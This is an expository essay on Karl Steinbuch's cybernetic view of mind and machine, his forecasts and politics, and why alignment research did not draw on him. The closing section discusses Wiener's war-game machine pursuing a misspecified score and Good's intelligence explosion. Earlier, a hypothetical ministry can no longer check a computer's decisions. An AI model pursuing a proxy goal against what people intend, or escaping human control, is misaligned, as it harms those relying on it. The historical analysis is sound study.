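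Steinbuch's example of conscious behavior is a person who hears someone call from across the street and decides whether to cross by looking at the traffic light. A small table can completely describe how these two signals, the call and the light, produce a third.

| Someone calls | The light is green | The person crosses |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes |

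Two switches in series act as the logical connection "and", because current flows only if both are closed. An assigner (*Zuordner*) is a circuit that gives a fixed output for each combination of inputs. Engineers can build any assigner from "and", "or" and "not" circuits, however irregular the relation between its inputs and outputs.

Steinbuch's example of an unconscious process is a person recognizing a face in a distribution of black and white. In principle, a table could describe this too, with the brightness of each spot as an input and "face" or "no face" as the output. But each additional input doubles the number of rows, so *n* inputs need 2^*n* rows. The street example has two inputs and four rows. A picture of only ten by ten spots, each black or white, needs 2^100 rows, or about 1.3 × 10^30, which is too many to write down or build one by one.

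This supports Steinbuch in principle. A circuit could produce any fixed response to a limited number of signals, so recognising a face requires nothing more. But calling perception a logical connection tells us little, because the same is true of any reliable response. The hard part is finding a circuit of reasonable size that ignores the differences that don't matter. Steinbuch opens the chapter with the lines from Goethe's *Faust* in which Mephistopheles mocks the study of logic for lacing the mind into Spanish boots, an instrument of torture, so he evidently knew how the subject looked to outsiders.

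In his 1961 article on the learning matrix, Steinbuch also places consciousness between perception and action. The amount of information falls greatly on its way in from the senses and grows greatly on its way out to the muscles, and consciousness handles only the small, heavily processed amount in between. A driver's eyes, for example, receive a constantly changing pattern of light, but the driver notices only that the car in front is braking. The decision to brake then leads to commands to a great many muscle fibres. This plausibly explains why people are unaware of most of what their brains do, but it doesn't explain why anything at the stage in between should be conscious.

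Steinbuch also argued that the age of computers urgently needed a "semantic" information theory. Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much information a message carries, regardless of what the message is about. A yes-or-no answer with even odds carries one bit, whether the question is about lunch or a heart operation. Steinbuch reasoned that computers create new meanings by processing messages. Günther had held that the calculators of 1952 only transformed information that people had given them.

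The two men were partly using different words. In the learning matrix, a meaning is the output line that responds to a set of features, and a machine can produce a response that nobody entered. Steinbuch's use of "meaning" makes it easy to miss the further question of whether the machine understands the response.

### What the brain and the computer have in common

Steinbuch writes on page 258 that the brain and the computer have very little in common. He finds no noteworthy agreement in their material, their structure or their essential functional properties. Their only similarity, he writes, is that both achieve results that one can call "mental".

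Steinbuch can use computers to show that physical things are capable of mental work, but he needs evidence from biology to show how people do it, because the same task can be done in different ways. A sundial and a quartz watch both tell the time, but nobody would learn how a quartz crystal vibrates by studying a sundial.

Steinbuch's comparisons of human and machine abilities mostly favour the brain. In a 1960 paper, he named its huge storage capacity as its greatest advantage over computers, though he expected the lead to be temporary. Computers were already faster. In one second, SEL's ER 56 could do as many additions as a person could do in nearly an hour at one addition a second.

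In the chapter *Zeichenerkennung* ("Character Recognition") of the 1961 edition, Steinbuch says that artificial devices are more obviously inferior to organic ones in seeing than in any other field. He opens the chapter by disagreeing with a famous nineteenth-century physicist, presumably Hermann von Helmholtz, who supposedly said that he would dismiss an optician who supplied him with anything as imperfect as the human eye.

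The physicist was judging the eye as an optical instrument, and it does have real optical faults, such as blurred edges and a blind spot. Steinbuch was thinking of the whole system that turns light into a recognised object. He opened the chapter with a remark by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett that perceiving means selecting from an abundance, leaving out what is superfluous and giving the rest a meaning. Engineers had made only a modest start on reproducing this process in machines. A 1960 article on Steinbuch's reading list describes the development of a machine that read typewritten digits.

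Elsewhere in the book, Steinbuch says that the performance, reliability and efficiency of the human brain are beyond engineers' reach, and that they can only admire them. This seems to contradict his statement that a system of the brain's size and complexity is merely a matter of effort. Perhaps he means that engineers could match what the brain does, but only with a machine that needs far more space and power and breaks down more often. Both statements would then be consistent, and such a machine could still become cleverer than its builders.

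### Would machines become more intelligent?

Steinbuch's main thesis does not imply that machines will surpass people. Scientists may be able to explain something completely, such as a hurricane, without being able to build it, and engineers may be able to build something without being able to improve on it. Steinbuch therefore needs further premises about technical progress to argue from explanation to superiority.

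He supplied some of them in an article on machine intelligence and character recognition in *Die Naturwissenschaften* in 1971, the year of the fourth edition. He wrote that the field was suffering from the still-unfulfilled expectations of the 1950s, and from some resignation as researchers realised how large the task was. He nevertheless saw no reason to assume that machine intelligence would suddenly run into an insurmountable difficulty, such as a mental function that cybernetics could not explain.

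Steinbuch thought programming sufficiently large general-purpose computers would solve complicated recognition problems, such as diagnosis from X-ray images. Until such computers existed, research on problem-solving automata was only of theoretical interest, but it showed what computers might do and prepared people for a time when computers would be "possibly 'more intelligent'" than humans.

| Ability | Steinbuch's judgement | When machines might catch up |
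|---|---|---|
| Storage (1960) | The brain's greatest advantage | No date, but the lead is temporary |
| Vision (1961) | Machines more obviously inferior than in any other field | No date |
| Diagnosis from X-rays (1971) | A computer could do it | When computers are large enough |
| Intelligence in general (1971) | Computers may surpass people | "Possibly", one day |

The last entry is his strongest claim in these sources, but he qualifies it. He writes "possibly", so he doesn't commit to it happening. He also puts "more intelligent" in quotation marks, which suggests that he either doubted whether the word applied to machines or expected his readers to object to it. He doesn't name any abilities that would always remain exclusive to humans, or a year in which computers would overtake them.

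The argument for taking the possibility seriously is stronger than this cautious wording suggests. If Steinbuch is right that no mental function lies beyond physics, machines have no special reason to stop improving at the human level. A computer can also be much larger than a brain, which has to fit into a skull, and Steinbuch had already said that computer memories were growing quickly.

By late 2026, AI had gone beyond this forecast in mathematics, solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Living things have kept their lead longer in controlling a body. Steinbuch's "possibly" now looks too cautious, and he was right that machines would face no insurmountable obstacle in the kinds of problem-solving he had in mind. But these results don't settle his thesis about people, because they don't show that a mathematician's brain finds a proof the same way AI does.

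### Objections from scientists and philosophers

In a critique of cybernetics published in German in 1966, the American information scientist Mortimer Taube accused researchers who compared people with machines of arguing in a circle because they "discovered" only what they had already assumed. Aumann thinks the charge fits Steinbuch. In this kind of argument, an engineer builds a machine based on an idea of how the brain works, sees it do something the brain also does, and concludes that the brain works like the machine.

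If the learning matrix reads a vowel correctly, this is evidence that counting matching features can work, but little evidence of whether a child learning to read counts anything. Aumann adds that Steinbuch had only a superficial knowledge of biology and modelled mental functions as he imagined them. Hassenstein and Bauer also objected to the matrix as a model of intelligence or the brain.

Steinbuch's remark on page 258 protects him from part of this criticism. If brain and computer share only their results, he is not inferring how the brain works from how the computer works. He is concluding only that some mental work is possible without anything beyond physics, and Taube's charge of circularity does not apply to that conclusion. But a cybernetic anthropology is supposed to explain human beings, so Steinbuch has to go further, and for that he needs the biology that Aumann finds missing.

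Another problem is whether one can divide the mind into functions at all. The psychologist Norbert Bischof discussed it at the 1967 university weeks in Alpbach, Austria. Steinbuch also lectured there, on a "hypothetical cognitive system" that had its own chapter in the 1971 edition of *Automat und Mensch*. In *Kybernetik in Biologie und Psychologie*, Bischof (1968) describes two earlier schools. The older one treated behaviour as a collection of separate reflexes joined together afterwards, and saw the organism as a rigid machine, like clockwork or a vending machine. The other insisted that an organism always acts as a whole.

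The neurologist Kurt Goldstein, whom Bischof places in the second school, held that seeing, moving and feeling are parts of a single process, which observers separate only later. For example, he said people perceive their surroundings less vividly while they are thinking hard. If he is right, an engineer who reproduces vision, memory and calculation one at a time has not yet reproduced how they affect each other, and Steinbuch's inference from single functions to the whole mind is not valid.

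This objection is good against a pile of separate machines but much weaker against the thesis, which refers to the interaction of the parts as well as their arrangement. Engineers can also build machines whose parts compete for a limited resource. Bischof presents biological cybernetics as a synthesis of the two schools. It could take from the second school the insight that an organism's behaviour changes the stimuli it receives, so that the reflex arc closes into a circle.

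Bischof also points out that some sense organs are active without any stimulus. The semicircular canals of the ear, which measure the head's rotation, steadily send impulses to the brain even when the head is still. An organism therefore does not simply wait for input, although Steinbuch's sequence of intake, processing, storage and output can give that impression. A machine could also be active without input if it contained a clock or a random generator.

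### The religious debate

Churches also took notice of cybernetics. The Protestant church's centre for questions of world view in Stuttgart published Reblin's *Kybernetik und Menschenbild* ("Cybernetics and the Image of Man") in 1968. In 1970 it published *Der Mensch und die Denkmaschine* ("Man and the Thinking Machine"), whose subtitle describes cybernetics as a challenge to "us". Büchel's *Mensch und Automat* (1969) surveyed the literature on cybernetics for readers of the Jesuit monthly *Stimmen der Zeit*. The programme at Alpbach included one talk on the first difficulties of a conversation between cybernetics and theology and another on freedom, consciousness and automata.

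Librarians catalogued both Protestant booklets under dogmatics and theological anthropology, the part of theology that deals with what a human being is. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the churches, like Steinbuch, thought the question was more about people than about what machines might do.

Believers would object to the thesis because, if the arrangement and interaction of physical parts completely explain a person's mental life, an immaterial soul has no role in it. They might also ask how people can be responsible for anything if their parts simply follow the laws of physics. Nonbelievers can ask the same question, but the thesis alone does not rule out responsibility. Many philosophers think that people are responsible for actions that come from their own reasons and deliberation, even if these have physical causes.

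Steinbuch replied that his conviction implied no low opinion of human beings, and he praised the brain as something the engineer can only admire. The reply is friendly, but it does not answer someone who believes in a soul, because that person's objection is not about the brain's reliability. It is also a risky defence of human dignity, because it relies on what engineers cannot do, and Steinbuch himself expected them to do more and more. If people deserve respect only because no machine can match them, they would lose that respect once a machine could.

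His tone was not always so friendly. An editor's note in the 2016 edition of the philosopher Günther's *Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen* (The Consciousness of Machines) explains that Steinbuch borrowed the word *Hinterweltler* from Nietzsche to attack a society that was sleeping through the arrival of computer science. Nietzsche had used it for people who believe in another world behind this one. The word was effective as polemic because it also sounds like the German for a backwoodsman, but using it dismisses belief in something beyond physics as backward without arguing against it.

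### Control, goals and the four questions

Several of Steinbuch's contemporaries had reassured the public by naming an ability that they said only people have. Balke named creativity, Baranowsky named having ideas, and Sauer named setting oneself problems. Steinbuch's thesis implies that a machine could in principle have all of these abilities. Anyone who accepted it therefore lost a popular reason to believe that people would always remain in charge.

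That follows from Steinbuch's thesis, but he did not give it as a warning. It also doesn't settle whether people could stop such a machine, since a very intelligent machine might still have an accessible switch, and a stupid one might run a process too fast for anybody to stop. The thesis also bears on goals. If choosing a purpose is information processing, it is not in principle reserved for people, and someone would have to decide which purposes a machine may set for itself.

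In the passages that Aumann quotes from *Automat und Mensch*, Steinbuch does not mention machines ruling people, who sets their goals, or control breaking down. The book may discuss these subjects elsewhere. Aumann was writing about the learning matrix and quotes the book for its picture of human beings, while the 1971 edition also has chapters on control engineering and on cybernetics and organisation, where such remarks would belong. The entries for control and goals are therefore "open" rather than "no" or "silent".

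Steinbuch answers the other two questions more clearly. He expects machines to take over particular mental tasks, including difficult ones such as reading X-rays. In the 1971 article, he thinks it possible that computers will surpass people in general intelligence and knows of no obstacle in principle. The quotations from the book support only the weaker claim that no part of the human mind is beyond physical explanation.

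## Steinbuch's informed society and his programme for West Germany

After *Automat und Mensch*, Steinbuch turned to society in three more bestsellers. *Die informierte Gesellschaft* ("The Informed Society", 1966) is about the technology that stores and transmits information, and *Falsch programmiert* ("Wrongly Programmed", 1968) is about West Germany's failure to prepare for the future. *Programm 2000* (1970), judging by its title, offers a remedy. In these books Steinbuch worried much more about how people think than about what machines might do.

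### The turn to a rational age

By an "informed society", Steinbuch meant one that organises itself around the technical storage, processing and delivery of information. His 1966 book *Die informierte Gesellschaft*, subtitled "History and Future of Communications Technology", sold well, and the 1969 Rowohlt paperback was already in its 31st to 40th thousand copies. In *Informierte Welt*, Schmolke (1974) recalls that many politicians and young scientists read the book as the programme of a new Enlightenment inspired by cybernetics. Schmolke considers Steinbuch accurate about the technology and, despite some scepticism, confident about the future.

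Steinbuch suspected that humanity was passing from an irrational age to a rational, scientific one. He named four causes.

- Psychoanalysis had discovered that people can analyse the unconscious rationally.
- Cybernetics had discovered that explaining mental processes requires no assumptions beyond physics.
- Modern transport and communications were confronting different cultures with one another.
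- Nuclear weapons made it politically necessary to dismantle ideologies.

The second cause is described as a discovery, but it is the unproven thesis of *Automat und Mensch*. The third could also have the opposite effect, since people who meet a foreign culture sometimes hold their own beliefs more firmly. The fourth is a reason for people to become more rational, but they may fail to do so however urgent it is.

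Steinbuch also wanted a "new ethics" free of ideology. Scientists can tell a government how many lives a new hospital would save and what it would cost, but their findings don't determine how to weigh those lives against a school that the government could build for the same money. Even with an ethics free of ideology, people would still have to answer such questions, and they would disagree.

### The forecasts and their outcomes

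Steinbuch's best technical forecast was about computer storage. According to *Mitbegründer der Informatik* (2017), a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, he showed in the mid-1960s that storage had been growing exponentially and conjectured that this would continue. The institute dates this to a year before Moore's law, the American engineer Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling.

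If capacity doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*T*)

Small differences in *T* have large effects over long periods. Capacity that doubles every two years grows about 131,000-fold between 1966 and 2000, while capacity that doubles every three years grows only about 2,600-fold. A forecaster who correctly predicts exponential growth can therefore still misjudge the result by a factor of fifty.

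Ulrich (1980), in *Technikprognosen*, checked forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s against what had happened and drew up half-ironic rules for forecasters. One is to avoid extrapolating growth of more than 5 per cent a year for longer than ten years, unless the process has only just begun. Steinbuch's conjecture of a doubling every two years, or growth of 41 per cent a year, would have looked reckless by this rule. It came true because computing had only just begun, although nobody in 1966 could know how long the early stage would last.

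Steinbuch also described "information banks", which KIT compares to today's search engines. An information bank would hold the contents of books in a computer and return the part that answers a question, whereas a library lends whole books, and only to readers who know which one to ask for. A doctor with an unusual patient could use an information bank to find, within a minute, a case report that they might otherwise never learn exists.

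| Forecast | Steinbuch's date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computer storage goes on growing exponentially | None | True for decades |
| Information banks answer questions | None | Search engines do this, and became common in the 1990s |
| People watch films and read text messages on portable minicomputers | After 2000 | True, with smartphones |
| Networks connect computers with each other and with objects | None | True |
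| Humanity enters a rational age | Already beginning | No clear sign of it |

Some of these successes are hard to judge because the predictions are undated. In 1980 Ulrich listed databases with a direct line to the consumer's home among the things people had expected in vain, but a reader in 2000 would have called the prediction of information banks a clear success.

The list also favours Steinbuch, because KIT compiled most of it for his hundredth birthday and had little reason to look for his mistakes. Ulrich estimates that about 25 per cent of the period's forecasts about computing and 15 per cent of those about automation came true. He doesn't calculate a rate for Steinbuch, and doubts that such personal scores mean much, because a forecaster can be right by luck. The five forecasts here aren't a fair sample of Steinbuch's, so the four that came true don't show that he was remarkably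 accurate.

Ulrich found that forecasters had sometimes predicted technical details such as storage density very exactly, but had done much worse on social effects and had hardly noticed problems such as data protection. He placed expectations about information technology between two poles: the hope of an informed society, citing Steinbuch, and the fear of a controlled and manipulated one, citing George Orwell. Both poles are about what people do with the technology, since even the screens in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* work perfectly for the people who own them.

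### A wrongly programmed society

In *Falsch programmiert* Steinbuch writes that "the German problem is wrongly programmed intelligence." West Germany was falling behind the United States in technology, its schools were in a miserable state, and anti-democratic forces were gaining ground. Steinbuch blamed the Germans' philosophy, not a lack of diligence, courage or intelligence.

Heyder quoted the book at length in *Auf falschem Kurs in die Zukunft?*, a review published in May 1968 in the trade unions' journal, *Gewerkschaftliche Monatshefte*. Steinbuch calls the prevailing way of thinking the *Hinterwelt* ("world behind"), a word he borrowed from Nietzsche, and traces it to Romanticism and political reaction. He argues that it tempts people to waste their energy on another world when they could be living well in this one, and that it keeps society from thinking seriously about its future,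 which leaves everything to chance. He also argues that its adherents control education, journalism and appointments, so competing ideas never get established.

The most serious part of Steinbuch's argument is about the Nazi period. He writes that harmless family men signed deportation orders as correctly and indifferently as they had once filled in delivery notes for children's milk. He attributes this to the belief that mind and body belong to two different worlds, which he thinks separates thought from action and morality from conduct. He calls the philosophers who taught this belief the programmers of the Nazis.

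His description of the officials is convincing, but his explanation is not. Many people in other countries believed in an immaterial soul without organising deportations, and many Germans resisted the Nazis because of their religion. Steinbuch's own life also counts against his explanation. He had studied physics and engineering, the kind of education he later recommended as a cure, yet he had belonged to the Nazi students' league and the Nazi Party. According to KIT (2023), which cites a 2020 article by Anton Guhl, he identified with unacceptable acts of war as a young man. He could answer that his schooling had already programmed him wrongly, but then almost any case would fit the theory.

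Steinbuch includes himself when he writes that "we all" failed to dispute the regime's legitimacy. He also admits that reason has limits. A rationalist has nothing to offer someone who needs comfort, he says, and the rational world provides no substitute for faith. He accuses the churches of always doing the right thing too late, but worries what would become of a society that gave up Christianity altogether.

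Steinbuch's remedy is education. He expects that people will less and less often be able to rely on behaviour programmed in advance for familiar situations. They will have to act sensibly in situations nobody can foresee, so he thinks they should learn logic, semantics and cybernetics. In 1959 he had argued for learning automata on the same grounds.

If the future is unforeseeable, "wrongly programmed" is also a misleading title, because even a better program would soon be out of date and the country would need people who can question whatever program they have. Steinbuch makes this point himself when he asks for critical minds and intellectual experiments in place of conformists. But he also quotes with approval a demand to "reprogram" the whole education system. Citizens in a democracy can reasonably object to being programmed, since a programmer alone decides what a computer should do.

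### The steersman and his goals

Steinbuch wanted West Germans to draw up concrete utopias for life one, two or three generations ahead, in a form that others could criticise. His own proposal was a "cybernetic state", in which all functions would be perfected by reason but serve only conscious human goals. People would be the state's *Kybernetes*, or steersman, and would set its standards and goals. They were not to let supposed practical constraints (*Sachzwänge*) distract them. Schelsky had forecast the opposite, rule by technical necessity.

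He then declared himself a democratic socialist, arguing that everyone suffers from wrong decisions and so has a right to take part in making decisions. He thought it fairly certain that once technology was perfect, society would have to control raw materials, energy sources and the means of communication. He also considered socialism the only system that could sensibly distribute the work still left for people and its benefits. West Germany instead admitted private broadcasters in the 1980s, and the united country privatised its telephone company in the 1990s. Working hours per person have fallen a good deal, but there is still work for people to do.

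In the book Steinbuch considers where a system's scale of values should come from, a question he had passed over when he described his learning matrix dipole. He writes that studying how decisions are made shows how important the value system is. In his view, any future value system must serve human life, match the facts and be something people can put into practice over time. He admits that hardly anyone will object to demands this abstract, and that the trouble starts when someone makes them concrete. At that point he wants experienced anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists to count for more than "old parchments".

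The experts could help with part of this. A psychologist can find out whether long commutes make people unhappy, but has no special authority to decide whether happiness matters more than cheap housing. Steinbuch's preference for experts is also hard to reconcile with his statement that everyone should take part. Klaus Nippert, the archivist at Karlsruhe, says in KIT's press release that Steinbuch thought little of participatory structures and understood politics as "central steering". Nippert adds that such views were common at the time. The 1968 book's passage on participation is clear enough, so either Steinbuch did not mean it very seriously or he soon changed his mind.

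Steinbuch's best observation about goals is his complaint that trade balances and share prices shape society's values more than people's welfare does. A trade balance stands in for prosperity, as the thermostat's sensor stands in for comfort. A government may improve its trade balance and still leave its citizens worse off, for instance by holding down wages so that exports rise and people can afford fewer imports. Steinbuch therefore understood that a system can work efficiently towards something people do not want, but he applied this to the economy and not to automata.

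### Steinbuch, Flechtheim and the futurologists

By the late 1960s Steinbuch was one of a small group of West German scholars who studied the future professionally. Another was the political scientist Ossip K. Flechtheim, who had coined the word "futurology". Steinbuch's approach was close to that of the American forecaster Herman Kahn, who extrapolated trends. Flechtheim and the writer Robert Jungk wanted futurology to criticise society and help liberate people.

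Flechtheim was more wary of knowledge than Steinbuch. Heyder quotes a 1966 essay in which Flechtheim writes that knowledge can also endanger us, despite our belief in its liberating power. He still wanted to pursue it, because nobody could stop technological knowledge from advancing, and giving up progress in the social sciences would then only make the problems worse. He thought a responsible futurologist could only keep working for a rational and humane use of knowledge, aware of how large the risk was.

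The conclusion depends on what "stop" means. People can't easily forget how to build a nuclear weapon, but governments can agree not to test one in the atmosphere, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did in 1963. Flechtheim's point about knowledge allows for this, since he asks people to use it carefully. If particular uses can be stopped, knowing the size of the risk helps people decide which ones to forbid and make the permitted ones more humane.

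Neither man was thinking of machines that escape their makers. Flechtheim says that people cannot halt the growth of knowledge as a whole, which is a much broader claim than saying they cannot switch off a computer. IZT (2022), a Berlin institute for futures studies, reproduces a list of seven great crises that he published in 1987. The list includes the arms race, hunger, the destruction of the environment, repression and the individual's loss of identity, but no crisis caused by intelligent machines. It does include "overplanning", a danger that Steinbuch's cybernetic state would have faced.

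Steinbuch and Flechtheim did differ, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. Heyder groups them with the sociologist Richard F. Behrendt as scholars who wanted to plan for the development of human communities as well as technology. Behrendt thought that people's understanding of society lagged dangerously behind their technical abilities, so that they could either bring about the greatest welfare or destroy themselves. Steinbuch would have agreed, though he was more confident than Flechtheim that more rational thinking was the answer.

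West German readers could find bolder forecasts elsewhere. In September 1968 Rainer Waterkamp surveyed futurologists' expectations in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, a supplement to the newspaper *Das Parlament* (Steger and Waterkamp 1968). Citing the American political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski, he reported that by the end of the century computers would equal human thought and be capable of creative work. Combined with robots, they might even act like people. Waterkamp reported that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, expected much of the population to have no job, and that earning a living might become a privilege. He nevertheless found most futurologists optimistic. The idea of machines equalling or surpassing humans was familiar by then, and these forecasters mostly discussed what people would do with their free time.

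### Critics and the problem of too much information

Heyder's review is almost entirely favourable. He calls Steinbuch courageous and right, and compares him to a steersman who has plotted the course more or less correctly. The praise is unsurprising, since the review appeared in a union journal and Steinbuch was a famous engineer who had come out for socialism. But Heyder doesn't ask who would draw up the new programme, or what automation would do to the jobs of the journal's readers, although the unions had been arguing about this for a decade.

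Schmolke raised a stronger objection in 1974. He thought that many people after the war had come to believe that more information would automatically mean more progress, and he questioned the equation "informed world, better world". By his figures, radio output was growing faster than the time people spent on media. The nine regional broadcasters of the ARD, the public broadcasting network, transmitted 13 years' worth of radio programmes in 1963 and 20 years' worth in 1972, an increase of about half. The time the average West German spent on television, radio and newspapers rose by 14 per cent, from 3 hours and 8 minutes a day in 1964 to 3 hours and 34 minutes in 1970.

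Scientists had the same problem. A physiologist reading 240 pages a day in 1879 could read a year's journals in his field in 37 days and 4 hours. By 1930 this would have taken more than a year, and by 1940 more than two, so even someone who did nothing else would have fallen further behind every day.

Somebody therefore has to select the news. Schmolke reports that the German Press Agency received 450,000 to 500,000 words a day and passed on 40,000 to 45,000, about one in eleven. He points out that editors have no reliable standard for selecting fairly and base their choices partly on considerations unrelated to the content of the news.

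An information bank would help the physiologist, who could ask for the ten articles that matter, but it would need a rule for picking them. If it picked the articles that other users had requested most often, it would favour well-known work, and a correct but neglected result might stay neglected. The physiologist would see only the ten articles and could not easily notice what was missing. Users would then be badly informed even though the machine worked exactly as its operators had instructed.

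Schmolke noted that Steinbuch had already become more sceptical by then. In 1978 Steinbuch published *Maßlos informiert* ("Informed Beyond Measure"), subtitled "The Expropriation of Our Thinking". It has chapters on the "scandal" of how people produce information, on the limits of computers and on "the informational inadequacy of man". One heading describes thinking as an all-too-small workshop, and another is "At the Limits of the Enlightenment". Ten years earlier he had called the computer a catalyst of enlightenment. In the new headings he concedes Schmolke's main point, that people's capacity to take in information does not grow with the supply. He also shifts the blame, since in the chapters on media and politics he treats information as something people use to gain power over others.

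The phrase remained in use after the dispute ended. In *Informationsgesellschaft*, published in the same union journal, Kuhlen (1987) complained that "information society" had become a political slogan and asked whether it meant a computerised society or an informed one. He wrote that people who used the term usually did not have in mind information that carries meaning and helps someone to act.

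### From the Social Democrats to the far right

Steinbuch's politics changed more than his ideas about technology. In the late 1960s he sympathised with the Social Democrats (SPD), and after the 1969 election he was mentioned as a possible minister for education and science under Willy Brandt. In October 1970 he spoke to a union of salaried employees on the "technical intelligentsia as a political force", a talk included in the KIT-Archiv's *Manuskripte 1970/71*. According to the KIT-Archiv's biography, he was still advising the SPD on research policy in 1971. In 1972 he moved to the Christian Democrats (CDU).

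Signs of the break had appeared earlier. In 1969 and 1972, Steinbuch wrote open letters to Brandt demanding more reason and more respect for the law at the universities, where students were in revolt. Many newspapers printed the letters, and his own university debated how far professors should engage in politics. In *Kurskorrektur* ("Course Correction", 1973) he attacked the views of the left, and in a 1984 bestseller he asked whether Germans had to live with "the left-wing lie".

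Steinbuch kept moving to the right after he retired in 1980. In old age he regularly wrote for magazines close to the NPD, a right-wing extremist party. His former university, KIT, describes this as a turn to right-wing extremism in *Preventing Extremism* (2024). By then it had taken his name off its computing centre.

Steinbuch's views in 1968 did not make his later politics inevitable. Many people who believed in expert planning stayed with the SPD or became liberals. But after changing parties, he still believed that a wrong way of thinking had taken over education and the media, and that a few clear-headed outsiders could see it. In 1968 he blamed the heirs of Romanticism for this, and later he blamed the left.

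### People as the source of danger

These books support the view that Steinbuch feared national backwardness and people's misuse of information more than machines out of control. His fear of backwardness is strongest in 1968, and the misuse of information becomes his main subject only in 1978. But he also feared war and obedience, which this view leaves out. In 1966 he gives nuclear weapons as one of his four reasons for a rational age, and in 1968 he wants a society that does not use its enormous power for destruction. His passage on the deportation orders shows his fear of obedience.

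Steinbuch clearly expects machines to surpass people at particular tasks, since he writes that computers already extend human abilities through their speed, storage and superior methods of calculation. In the passages that Heyder and Schmolke quote, he defends the phrase "intelligent machines" but does not settle whether they will exceed human intelligence in general. In 1971 he called general superiority possible.

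Steinbuch denies that machines would take control, at least in the cybernetic state, because people set its goals. But this is a requirement he places on the design, and he gives no reason to think a real state would meet it. Suppose a ministry uses a computer to decide which regions get new hospitals. After twenty years, the officials who could do the calculation themselves have retired, and the minister signs whatever list the computer prints. People still officially set the goals, but nobody can tell whether the list serves those goals. Steinbuch tells his readers not to be misled by practical constraints, which is good advice but not much help to a minister who can't check the list.

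Steinbuch saw that a society can efficiently pursue the wrong measure, and he insisted that perfect functioning is worthless without the right purpose. In the quoted passages, he never applies these ideas to a learning machine, even though he had spent ten years trying to build one.

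## Why later alignment research did not draw on these writings

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, became a recognisable field in the early twenty-first century. Long before then, Steinbuch had described circuits that adapt to a given scale of values, and Günther had declared that a conscious robot needs a moral code. Neither man seems to have influenced the field, most likely because they predicted very capable machines without warning that people might lose control of them. Writing in German also limited their influence. Secrecy, politics and the decline of cybernetics explain less than one might expect.

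### Testing the claim of no influence

The claim that Steinbuch and Günther had no influence is likely but not certain, because the evidence for it is indirect. The most direct test would be to look for both names in histories of AI risk and in the reference lists of standard works such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). The claim does not rest on such a search. There may be a stray footnote, or an idea may have reached someone without its author's name.

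Bostrom names a different forerunner, the British mathematician I. J. Good, who was chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking group. In *Superintelligens* (2019), the Swedish edition of his book, Bostrom writes that progress in machine intelligence will probably not stop at the human level, and that Good may have been the first to state the essentials of this scenario, in 1965. Steinbuch's remark that computers might become "more intelligent" than people dates from 1971, so it would not have given him priority over Good.

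Researchers in the neighbouring field of neural networks forgot Steinbuch even in Germany. These networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections, became popular again in the mid-1980s. According to Aumann, knowledge then flowed only from the United States to Europe, without any reference to Steinbuch's learning matrix, and he gives a German textbook from 1990 as an example. If German neural network researchers did not cite Steinbuch, alignment researchers in California or Oxford were even less likely to.

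A recent paper fits this pattern. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) studies machine-learning methods that help choose their own training data, and has an appendix on the history of cybernetics. Its references include Wiener and Heinz von Foerster, who directed the University of Illinois laboratory where Günther worked from 1961 to 1972. They do not include Günther or Steinbuch, although Rodemann works in Munich. This is only one paper, and it is about learning theory rather than alignment.

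The sociologists Vogd and Harth (2023) are an exception. In *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*, they reread Günther in light of current AI and devote a subchapter of more than thirty pages to alignment. But they are introducing alignment to readers of Günther, which doesn't mean that alignment researchers have begun to read him.

### What Wiener and Good added

Alignment researchers did take up two English texts from the period. One is Wiener's 1960 article in *Science* on the moral and technical consequences of automation, which Russell quotes in *Human Compatible*. Wiener discussed a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that had learned to play draughts well enough to beat Samuel. He then considered the reply that a machine does only what people have assigned to it, which Sauer would give in Munich the following year.

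Wiener conceded that people might eventually understand anything a machine does, but he warned that it may act so much faster than they think that they understand it only after the damage is done. He concluded that if nobody can step in before the action is complete, people had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is "the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the scoring rules don't match what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country to win on points.

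Wiener combined three ideas that appear separately in the German texts, as remarks about progress, factory work and economics. Steinbuch expected automata to develop functions their designers had not thought of. Steeger complained in the engineers' journal that people react too slowly for modern machines. In 1968 Steinbuch saw that a trade balance is a poor measure of people's welfare. Together these ideas imply that a fast machine that learns could do great harm by pursuing a slightly wrong measure.

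Wiener's warning did reach West Germany, since his article also contains the argument about the clever and obedient slave that Baranowsky quoted in 1963. But later researchers could read Wiener in the original English, so they did not need Baranowsky.

The other text is Good's 1965 essay on the first "ultraintelligent" machine. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

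To see why he spoke of an explosion, suppose that each machine designs a successor that is twice as good at designing and therefore needs half the time. If the first design takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that six months, and the endless series takes only

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Physical limits would stop real machines well before the end of this series. The argument also depends on each doubling being equally hard. If each doubling is twice as hard as the last, every step takes two years, and progress is steady rather than explosive. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, which is more than his premises support.

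Steinbuch came close to arguing that machines could speed up their own development when he described the learning matrix as a circuit with which a computer could improve itself. But getting better at reading postcodes does not make a machine better at designing machines. Steinbuch had a reason to think that machine intelligence would meet no insurmountable obstacle, but he does not describe this kind of accelerating development in the passages that Aumann quotes.

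Günther's theory implies the opposite of Good's. In the 1952 afterword, Günther says that an engineer can only give a robot a language lower than the one used to design it. A robot that designed another would have to give it a still lower language, so each generation would be poorer than the last. Anyone who accepted this had no reason to fear an intelligence explosion.

### Language and reach

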